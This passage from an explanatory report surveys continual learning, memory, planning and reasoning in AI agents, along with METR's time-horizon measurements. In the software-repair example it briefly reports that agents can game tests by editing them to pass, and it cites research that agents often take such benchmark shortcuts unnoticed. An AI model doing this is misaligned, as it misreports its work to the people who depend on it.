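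| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant | Not tested | 20.2% | Not tested |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | Not tested | 8.6% | Not tested |

The simplest method, keeping the full history in the context window, got the best result, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats dedicated memory systems. The comparison within each model is less clear. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history at about the same cost. Gemini did slightly better with its own notes than with the full history, though by less than the margin of error. The evidence against ACE is stronger, since it cost more than three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much.

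The best system averaged 25.4%, but its results also varied widely between domains. The totals that Asawa and colleagues give for each domain imply that it achieved about 71% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting, roughly a quarter in the database, radio and software tasks, 7% in disease forecasting and 3% in poker. In the database task, part of the gain came from avoiding the complete failures that were common without memory, rather than from steady improvement.

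Memory can also make a system perform worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) over 120 poker hands when it played each hand without memory, but only about 115 when it had its own notes. There was plenty to learn, since the opponents followed fixed rules and a player who knew them could have won more than 1,100. The model may have done worse with notes because it applied its notes on one opponent to the next.

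### Early beliefs and late corrections

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly form a wrong belief early and keep it, even after feedback that their answers are wrong. The database task shows how this can happen. After question 20, a new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column is still there, and querying it returns a plausible number without an error. When the agent learns that its answer was wrong, it still has to work out which of its assumptions caused the mistake.

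It is reasonable to keep a belief after one failure. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it has the right price column, and a rejected answer is three times as likely if the column is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 86% after one rejection, 68% after two and 41% after three. But if the agent has recorded the column in its notes as a plain fact, without its confidence or the evidence, it may keep attributing the rejections to its queries.

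Asawa and colleagues give the most detail about two failures of other kinds. In sales forecasting, an agent decided from its latest score that it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York, so it predicted almost no growth for five years. After its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year. In disease forecasting, an agent had seen evidence in earlier studies about traits that the fifteenth report didn't cover, but it dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and gave them all the same estimate.

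These faults need different fixes. Telling agents to trust recent feedback more might correct the stubbornness, but it would make the overreaction worse. It also wouldn't help an agent that has the right evidence but fails to use it.

Asawa and colleagues also separate each system's gain on the first task after each change, when the agent can draw only on older experience, from its gain on the tasks that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes gained the most on the first tasks. Full history led to larger gains on the later tasks, but with GPT-5.4 it produced almost no gain on the first ones. Notes may therefore preserve general lessons better than a long transcript does. The evidence is thin because few tasks come directly after a change. In poker, only five of the 120 hands are the first in a stretch against an opponent.

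### Five assignments in a row

Continual Learning Exam is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task has five assignments, or levels, and the agent must pass one to reach the next.

In one task, a team's chips use an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent finds out which later bug fixes affect the chips, then tests whether one of the bugs makes a counter unreliable. Next it adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the result for a security review and writes notices for customers who already have the chips. At the third level, it needs to know that one fix relies on a signal the old design lacks, which it should have found at the first level.

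Agents keep their memories across all 120 tasks, but their model weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. The median system finished 8.3% of the tasks.

Strict marking partly explains these low figures. To pass a level, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, with an average of 27 items. If a system satisfied 97% of items and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only about 44% of levels of that length. Failing a level also ends the task, and the remaining levels count as failures. The marker is another AI agent, which agreed with people on 96.9% of items in a sample. That is nearly one disagreement for every 27 items, and a single item can decide a level. A system that worked well but never learned anything could therefore get a low score, so the completion rate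 is not a good measure of learning.

In one version of the exam, Zhao and colleagues gave agents a single attempt at each level. In the other, agents that failed a level could try once more after being told which part of the checklist they had failed. The best system scored 47.7% with the retry and 42.2% without it. Across 17 systems, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

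This improvement isn't good evidence of lasting learning. A second attempt helps even a system with no memory. If it passes a level 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will pass within two attempts 64% of the time. Feedback should help further, but an agent can use it to fix one report and then make the same mistake in the next. Chance probably plays some part, since one system did 1.3 points worse with the extra attempt.

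Zhao and colleagues recognize the problem and describe the experiment that would address it. Researchers would run the same agents again with the same feedback and number of attempts, but reset their memories before each task. If the agents that kept their memories did better, the difference would measure how much those memories helped. The evidence would be especially convincing if those agents passed more levels on the first attempt.

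### When experience helps and when it hurts

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning research problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout the series, while another started afresh on every problem.

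A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining experience and using it effectively are separate abilities. Doing equally good work in less time still shows useful learning, so the result is better than the final scores suggest. The early lead might also have mattered more if the problems had been too hard to finish in 30 minutes. Most of the comparisons are based on one pair of runs per series, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

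The choice of tasks strongly affects whether memory seems to help. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs for an agent's memory on coding, research and language tasks. The designs were hard to tell apart when the tasks were put in a sequence without controlling how they were related. Controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn new lessons. This makes sense, because even a good memory can't help with a task that has nothing in common with earlier ones. Shu and colleagues also found that the gains were often small outside the controlled sequences, and that memory sometimes made agents perform worse.

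Memory can hurt an agent's performance when the agent applies a lesson too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a series of code repairs in which agents saved skills from each round. A skill that helped with one family of bugs could improve or reduce overall performance, depending only on whether agents could also retrieve it for other families. The effect resembles catastrophic forgetting. Separate notes don't overwrite one another as weights can, but an irrelevant note can still spoil work the agent would otherwise have done well.

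Agents also seem to have trouble working out what lesson to draw. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) found that curated lessons reliably helped models from different families, but no automatic method of learning from experience produced a gain in every setting. Qin and colleagues gave their agents lessons that agents had written after earlier problems. Relevant lessons changed how the agents began, but did not consistently improve their final results. These findings suggest that current models can use a good lesson but are less reliable at writing one.

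*ContinualSkillBench* has 100 connected tasks in each of five domains. Working through the tasks in order generally improved performance, but the gain varied a great deal between models and domains.

### Whether the weights have to change

Asawa, Zhao, Qin and their colleagues tested only systems with fixed weights. Their results show that learning through stored text leaves a lot of room for improvement, but they don't show that changing the weights would be better. AI researchers and commentators have long disagreed about whether it would.

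Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, sets out both sides in his essay on learning on the job. Optimists about long contexts accept that models learn very inefficiently in training, at about a millionth of human efficiency by Patel's estimate. But they argue that a model is trained once and then used in billions of sessions, so how well it learns within a session matters more, and this has been improving with more reinforcement learning. If a context window could hold months of work, the model might not need changes to its weights. Optimists add that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing disappeared once developers used enough computation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects continual learning to prove easier than it looks.

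Patel's objection begins with how models practise programming, where a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same problem in identical copies of the same software. Models can't practise founding a company or winning an election this way, because one attempt takes months or years and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed to see what made the difference. To become good at such work, a system has to learn from a small amount of messy experience.

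This is a strong argument for efficient learning, but it doesn't establish where the system should keep what it learns. An agent that understood a business after six months of reading and writing in its context window would satisfy it. Patel therefore adds reasons for storing what a model learns in its weights. He argues that stored context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalize. He also thinks companies waste their most valuable data. Between 30% and 50% of an AI lab's computing power goes to serving users, and that work reveals the mistakes a model makes in real jobs, but the model learns little from it. He compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

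Notes and saved skills also compress experience, which weakens compression as an argument for updating a model's weights. The argument is stronger for expertise that is hard to put into words. The point about wasted data is partly an argument for collecting more of it to train the next model, which would still leave each model's weights fixed during use.

Patel thinks the long-context approach has limits, and cites Amodei, who told him that a model trained on shorter texts may perform worse on long ones. Patel takes this to mean that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. An optimist could reply that Amodei was describing an engineering problem that training on longer texts would solve.

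Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also think AI systems still need the ability to learn on the job. Sutton argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, because every workplace has its own people and habits. Sutskever points out that people know little about most jobs when they start and rely on their ability to learn. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that a system could be general without learning, but, like Patel's argument about practice, they don't by themselves rule out general intelligence in a system that learns through its context.

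The existing tests partly support both sides. Keeping everything in context produced the best result on Continual Learning Bench, as optimists about long contexts would expect. But the best system still missed about three-quarters of the possible improvement, and the series had at most 120 tasks, far fewer than an employee does in a year. A more decisive test would use thousands of tasks and include systems that train on their own experience. If systems with fixed weights kept improving throughout, the case for changing the weights would be much weaker. If they levelled off while the others kept improving, Patel would probably be right.

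### People who cannot form new memories

Ben Thompson claims that AGI requires continuous learning. A generally intelligent person who could no longer learn would be a counterexample, and people with profound amnesia are the closest case.

The most famous case of amnesia is Henry Molaison, known during his lifetime as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he forgot almost every new event within minutes. He could still hold a conversation, reason and repeat a short list of digits. In 1955 his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation.

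Most people would say that Molaison was still generally intelligent. If they are right, general intelligence doesn't require memory for events beyond the current conversation. This suggests that a chatbot's failure to remember yesterday's conversation doesn't settle whether it is AGI.

Molaison could still learn some things, so his case does not refute Thompson. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved greatly over three days of practice, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. In the equation for continual learning, his experience still changed something like $\theta$, but he could add very little to his store of remembered events. A language model with a notes folder is almost the reverse, because it can record every attempt in detail but practice does not change its weights.

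Molaison had also spent 27 years learning before his operation. Like those of adults who lose language after a stroke, his case doesn't show whether a mind could have developed without the missing ability. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people who had suffered brain damage similar to Molaison's early in life and could not reliably remember what had happened during the day. They had nevertheless learned to speak and read, attended ordinary schools and knew a normal range of facts. They too had kept a way of learning, so even these cases don't show what would happen to a mind that could learn nothing.

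Molaison kept most of his general intelligence if the term means breadth of ability at a given moment, but he lost much of it if it means the ability to do most paid work, as in OpenAI's charter. He did simple assembly work at a rehabilitation centre, but after six months he couldn't describe where he worked or what he did there, and he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life.

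## How reasoning, planning and action are added to language models

Besides remembering, a system that does someone's job has to work out what to do and then do it. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from information, such as inferring from two receipts that a customer paid twice. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that should lead to a goal. Tool use means calling on something outside the model, such as a search engine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agency as acting, observing the effects and using that feedback to adapt. Autonomy is the ability to operate without outside guidance.

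A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a satnav plans a route but does not drive, and a thermostat can run a boiler for years without supervision or planning. Companies also emphasize different abilities when they define agents. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses autonomy. Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct its own process and choice of tools. A program that pays a user's bills every month by following a fixed script arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

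### Written steps and checkable answers

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may fail at a hard problem if it has to give the answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, spreads the work over many tokens. To multiply 17 by 24, the model can write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Each line enters the context window, so the next line needs only a small calculation. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, express the idea as

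$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\;\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, $z_t$ is the model's written thought and $a_t$ is its action or answer. The model writes the thought first, and the thought affects how probable each action is.

At first, users got models to reason in writing by asking them to. OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, got much better at it through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a score $r_i$, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

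$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable, while limiting how much the model can change at once. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an $A_i of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from them. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

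The score applies to a whole answer, so training also reinforces any useless steps in a correct answer. Over many attempts, steps that help should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Developers now use the same approach for whole sessions in which a model searches the web or runs code before a program scores the result.

### A software repair in five steps

ReAct, a method from 2022, adds reasoning to the agent's loop by having the model write a thought about the latest result before each action.

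In an invented example, an online shop takes 10% off a 100-dollar item and sells it for 90 dollars. A test of the shop's software fails because a customer who returns the item doesn't get the right refund. The table follows an agent as it repairs the software. Nothing leaves the context window, so at each step the model has everything from the rows above and the new material.

| Step | New in the context window | Thought | Action |
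|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal (make the test pass without breaking others) and a list of tools | Find out how the test fails | Run the failing test |
| 2 | The refund should be 90 but is 81 | 81 is 90% of 90, so the software probably takes off the discount twice | Open the code that calculates refunds |
| 3 | The code takes 10% off any price it receives | The discount doesn't belong here | Delete that line and run all the tests |
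| 4 | The refund is now 90, but a test of store credit fails, giving 50 instead of 45 | Store credit relies on the deleted line, so the plan was wrong | Restore the line and find everything that uses this code |
| 5 | Store credit sends the code the list price, but card refunds send the price after the discount | Card refunds should send the list price too | Change card refunds and run all the tests |

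All the tests now pass, and the agent stops. It revised its plan at step 4 because the full set of tests exposed the mistake and it could undo its edit. If it had rerun only the original test at step 3, it would have left a new bug in the software. A longer repair would probably also need stored notes or compaction.

The agent could also have made the test pass by changing it to expect 81, without fixing anything. A program that checks only whether tests pass would reward that change. Lassiter and Bent cite research showing that agents often take such shortcuts on benchmarks and that evaluations seldom detect them.

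### Searching among plans and dividing the work

ReAct follows one line of work at a time. Tree search, used in a method called Tree of Thoughts, has the model propose several next steps, scores each partial plan and continues with the most promising. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, it looks for the path

$$\tau^* \in \arg\max_\tau \sum_t \hat v(u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the partial plan at step $t$ and $\hat v$ is an estimate of how good it is. With three options at each of five steps, there are 243 complete plans. Keeping only the best two partial plans at every step reduces the work to 27 evaluations. But this can discard a good plan that looks poor early on. In the refund example, deleting the line might well have scored best at step 3, because it was the simplest fix for the visible fault.

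An agent can also search by actually carrying out several plans, provided the harness can return everything to its earlier state. This is easy with files, which the harness can copy, but an agent can't unsend an email to a customer.

For larger jobs, a main agent can give parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own context window. A sub-agent could read hundreds of files to find what uses the refund code and report back in two lines, which leaves more room in the main agent's context window. Another could act as a critic and check the repair without having read the reasoning behind it. But the agents have to communicate, and a two-line report may omit an important detail. Liu and colleagues list stability, efficient communication and trustworthiness among the challenges for such teams.

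### Simulated environments and cheap repetition

AI companies train agents in large collections of simulated environments, each with a task, tools and an automatic score. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes the bet that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach models to make progress on open-ended work for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity.

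Patel asks why models have improved much more slowly at using a computer than at programming, even though checking that an online order went through is as easy as checking that a software test passed. He argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can easily rerun it many times from the same starting point, as they can in programming. GRPO illustrates why this matters, because it learns only by comparing attempts at the same problem. Other kinds of reinforcement learning can use single attempts, but they still need many of them to separate good decisions from luck.

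A thousand agents can't practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of applications such as Gmail and Slack for agents to practise on, though this takes a lot of human labour. Patel expects that models that are good at programming will eventually build accurate copies themselves, and that computer use will improve quickly after that.

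The contrast between programming and computer use does not cleanly test Patel's explanation, because he mentions another likely cause, that pre-training includes much less good visual material than text. Comparing different kinds of computer use would be more informative. If Patel is right, agents should handle a popular email program, which developers can imitate, much better than a hospital's private booking system, even if the two look equally complicated on screen.

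If Patel's argument is correct, rapid progress in programming is a poor guide to how soon models will master work that nobody can simulate, such as winning a court case. The companies could still be right if practice in simulators produces skills general enough for such work. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether it would, even if spending on environments rose from billions of dollars to a trillion.

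### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% reliability, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The number of steps $H$ that it can complete with success rate $s$ is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
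|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy can let an agent complete much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. This may be one reason time horizons can grow quickly while scores on short questions barely move.

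Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly, since their accuracy changes during a task and they correct some of their mistakes. Even an imperfect check can make an agent much more reliable. Suppose the 99% reliable agent checks every step, detects nine out of ten errors, never rejects a correct step, and retries whenever it finds an error. The chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

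Errors waste more work when the agent discovers them late. If it learns at step 80 that step 20 was wrong, it may have to redo 60 steps, so it helps to run tests and save working versions often. Mistakes that stay in the context window can also lead to more mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by having the model make each move from the current state, without any record of earlier moves.

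In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues combined such isolation with voting. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the puzzle takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so their 20 disks required at least 1,048,575.

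Each call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, got the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and chose one move. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is one wrong alternative, the answer that first gets $k$ votes ahead is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

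With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and $k = 3$, a wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance that every move is right should be about 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting doesn't help if the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding badly formatted answers and very long ones, which were wrong about a tenth of the time. One difficult move still took 18 rounds of voting. The experiment is good evidence that checking can make very long tasks possible, but it tested only how reliably the model carried out a known strategy, and most jobs don't come with a strategy that divides them into a million nearly identical steps.

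### Whether models plan or imitate plans

A language model can write a fluent list of steps that doesn't work as a plan. Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues created the benchmark PlanBench to test whether models can plan. One of its tasks is Blocksworld, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) calls a canonical stress test of planning. The model has to rearrange stacks of blocks, holding only one at a time and never taking a block from under another. A list of moves can sound sensible even if the fourth move takes a block that the second one covered.

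PlanBench also includes a version of Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the familiar names but keeps the rules. This should lower the score of a model that has only learned what Blocksworld solutions usually look like, but it wouldn't affect a program that plans from the logic of the problem. Early language models did poorly even with the ordinary names, and some couldn't solve a single disguised problem.

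In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated this kind of test with newer models and much harder problems. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, checked every plan with a program and gave the models no tools. For comparison, they gave classical planners, programs written specially for such problems, up to 30 minutes per problem.

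| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 still depended heavily on familiar words, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems when the names changed. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often still recognized four of the eight domains, so it might have recalled solutions from its training. If recognition were the main explanation, it should have lost fewer problems in those four domains than in the others. According to the published results, it lost seven in each group, which is strong evidence that its success was not just recall.

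The classical planners still have some advantages. They run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialized chips. Gemini solved 16 problems about planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. Any valid plan counted, so the models didn't have to find a short one. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and started again, which is valid but inefficient.

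Planning ability also varies between models and kinds of problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of about 97% of selected PlanBench tasks without help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a planning pipeline built around it. The similarly named *Plan-Bench* (2026) is a different benchmark, for models that process images. On its multi-step planning questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.9%. A model that outperforms classical planners on formal descriptions may therefore plan badly from pictures, perhaps because it misreads them.

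### The Apple dispute

In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed almost completely beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) almost perfectly but began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves). Giving models the solution method didn't help. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they usually had plenty of room left.

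*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that a problem with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. The models it tested were very accurate when they wrote a program to print the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing all 32,767. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data. They also showed that running out of output space did not cause the failures, since with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40.

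*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation. It gave models an explicit rule for a relabelled Tower of Hanoi and asked them for increasingly long sequences of moves. Accuracy fell as it would if small random errors accumulated, which suggests that the models could follow the rule, but not reliably enough for long sequences.

A constant error rate per move can't explain Apple's results, though. If a model solves 31-move puzzles 97% of the time, it should solve 255-move puzzles about 78% of the time, far more often than the models Apple tested did. Errors must have become more frequent, either because the puzzle was larger or because the model's own answer was longer. The million-step experiment suggests the longer answer was the cause. When models made each move separately, their error rates hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks.

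Apple's best evidence that models imitate comes from a puzzle in which three actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The solution takes only 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of this puzzle. But the puzzle may simply require more planning than the Tower of Hanoi, because each crossing involves a choice among several groups of passengers, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

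All these models date from early 2025 or before. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, newer models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps. The puzzles were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but a fundamental limit now seems unlikely near the puzzle sizes where Apple found that models failed.

### An oracle that starts nothing

Even an agent that plans well usually waits for someone to give it a task. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* comment claiming that AGI has arrived, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that waiting for a task doesn't count against an agent's intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their example of the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. They argue that such a system would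 be intelligent, so "intelligence does not require autonomy".

Suppose the owner of the online shop consults this oracle about the failing test. She asks what to do first, does it, reports the result and asks what to do next. If the answers are accurate, she can repair the software without understanding it. A harness of a few lines of code could replace her, making the oracle part of an agent. Since the harness adds hardly any intelligence, the oracle must already have had nearly all of the agent's intelligence. This is a good argument that general intelligence doesn't require initiative. It doesn't show that planning is unnecessary, because an oracle that couldn't plan would fail when asked for a plan.

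Will Conner, a philosopher commenting on the *Nature* piece at Daily Nous, thinks the argument moves too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. An oracle could meet part of this requirement. The agent in the refund example formed the goal of finding everything that used the code when its first repair failed, and an oracle might need similar intermediate goals to answer hard questions. The oracle lacks only goals that don't come from anyone's request.

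Some people come close to this condition. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who might do nothing for hours unless someone prompted them, though their intellectual abilities remained largely normal. Like the patients with amnesia or aphasia, these patients had developed their abilities before the damage, so their cases don't show that a mind could become intelligent without initiative.

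The oracle example also assumes that the system already has the answers. A real machine would often have to find them by searching, asking questions or running experiments. To answer as wide a range of questions as the oracle, it would probably need to be able to act, even if it acted only on request.

Whether the oracle counts as AGI also depends on the definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. The oracle meets this definition only if giving someone else the right instructions counts as achieving the goal. It would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

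## How agentic reasoning is measured

Tests of agentic reasoning give a system a goal, let it act and check the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks that it has paid people to do so that it could measure how long they take. The ARC Prize Foundation uses small video games that the system has never seen, without instructions. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients have paid freelancers to complete. Results depend heavily on the choice of goal and on the harness, the software that lets the model act.

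### METR's time horizon

Solving 60% of a set of programming tasks could be impressive or trivial, depending on how hard the tasks are. METR therefore measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred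 tasks. (Agents made about eight attempts in the original experiments, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.)

METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $H$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$, the formula gives a success probability of one half.

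The Decoder reported that on METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so $(27/289)^\beta$ must equal 1/4, which makes $\beta$ about 0.585. Each doubling of a task's length then divides the odds of success by 1.5. An eight-hour task is 1.66 times as long as the 50% horizon, and $1.66^{0.585}$ is about 1.35, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1.35), or about 43%.

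The table compares this curve with the one expected if the model made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work.

| Length of task for a person | Success on the fitted curve | Success with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

The fitted curve is much flatter, probably because length is only one of the things that make a task hard for a model. METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes, support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore an average across tasks of that length, and someone who gives an agent the same kind of two-hour job every week may find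 that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

Many employers would want more than 80% reliability. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that point is far from the data used here to describe the curve, so the figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

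The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it doesn't directly measure how long an agent runs. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. If an agent takes one hour to finish a task that takes people eight, the task still counts as an eight-hour task.

### How fast the horizon is growing

The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new set, compared with every 165 days on the old one. The switch raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. In March, METR corrected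 a mistake in its curve fitting.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial reading of METR's data file, gives these later values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

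From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. METR considers the long-run trends at the two levels very similar, and the intervals are wide enough that the difference here may be noise. But the choice of level strongly affects forecasts. Sequoia forecasts that agents will reliably finish a full day of expert work by 2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that point in February 2026 if "reliably" means a 50% success rate, but was far short of it at 80%.

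The same choice matters for a month of work, about 167 hours. The dates below start from Claude Opus 4.6 and assume a constant growth rate.

| Standard of success | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% | Late summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The four dates span nearly three years, and uncertainty in the starting values would widen that range. They also depend on growth continuing far beyond the longest tasks METR can measure reliably.

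METR reached that limit in May 2026, when its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, researchers need both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, many curves fit the results about equally well.

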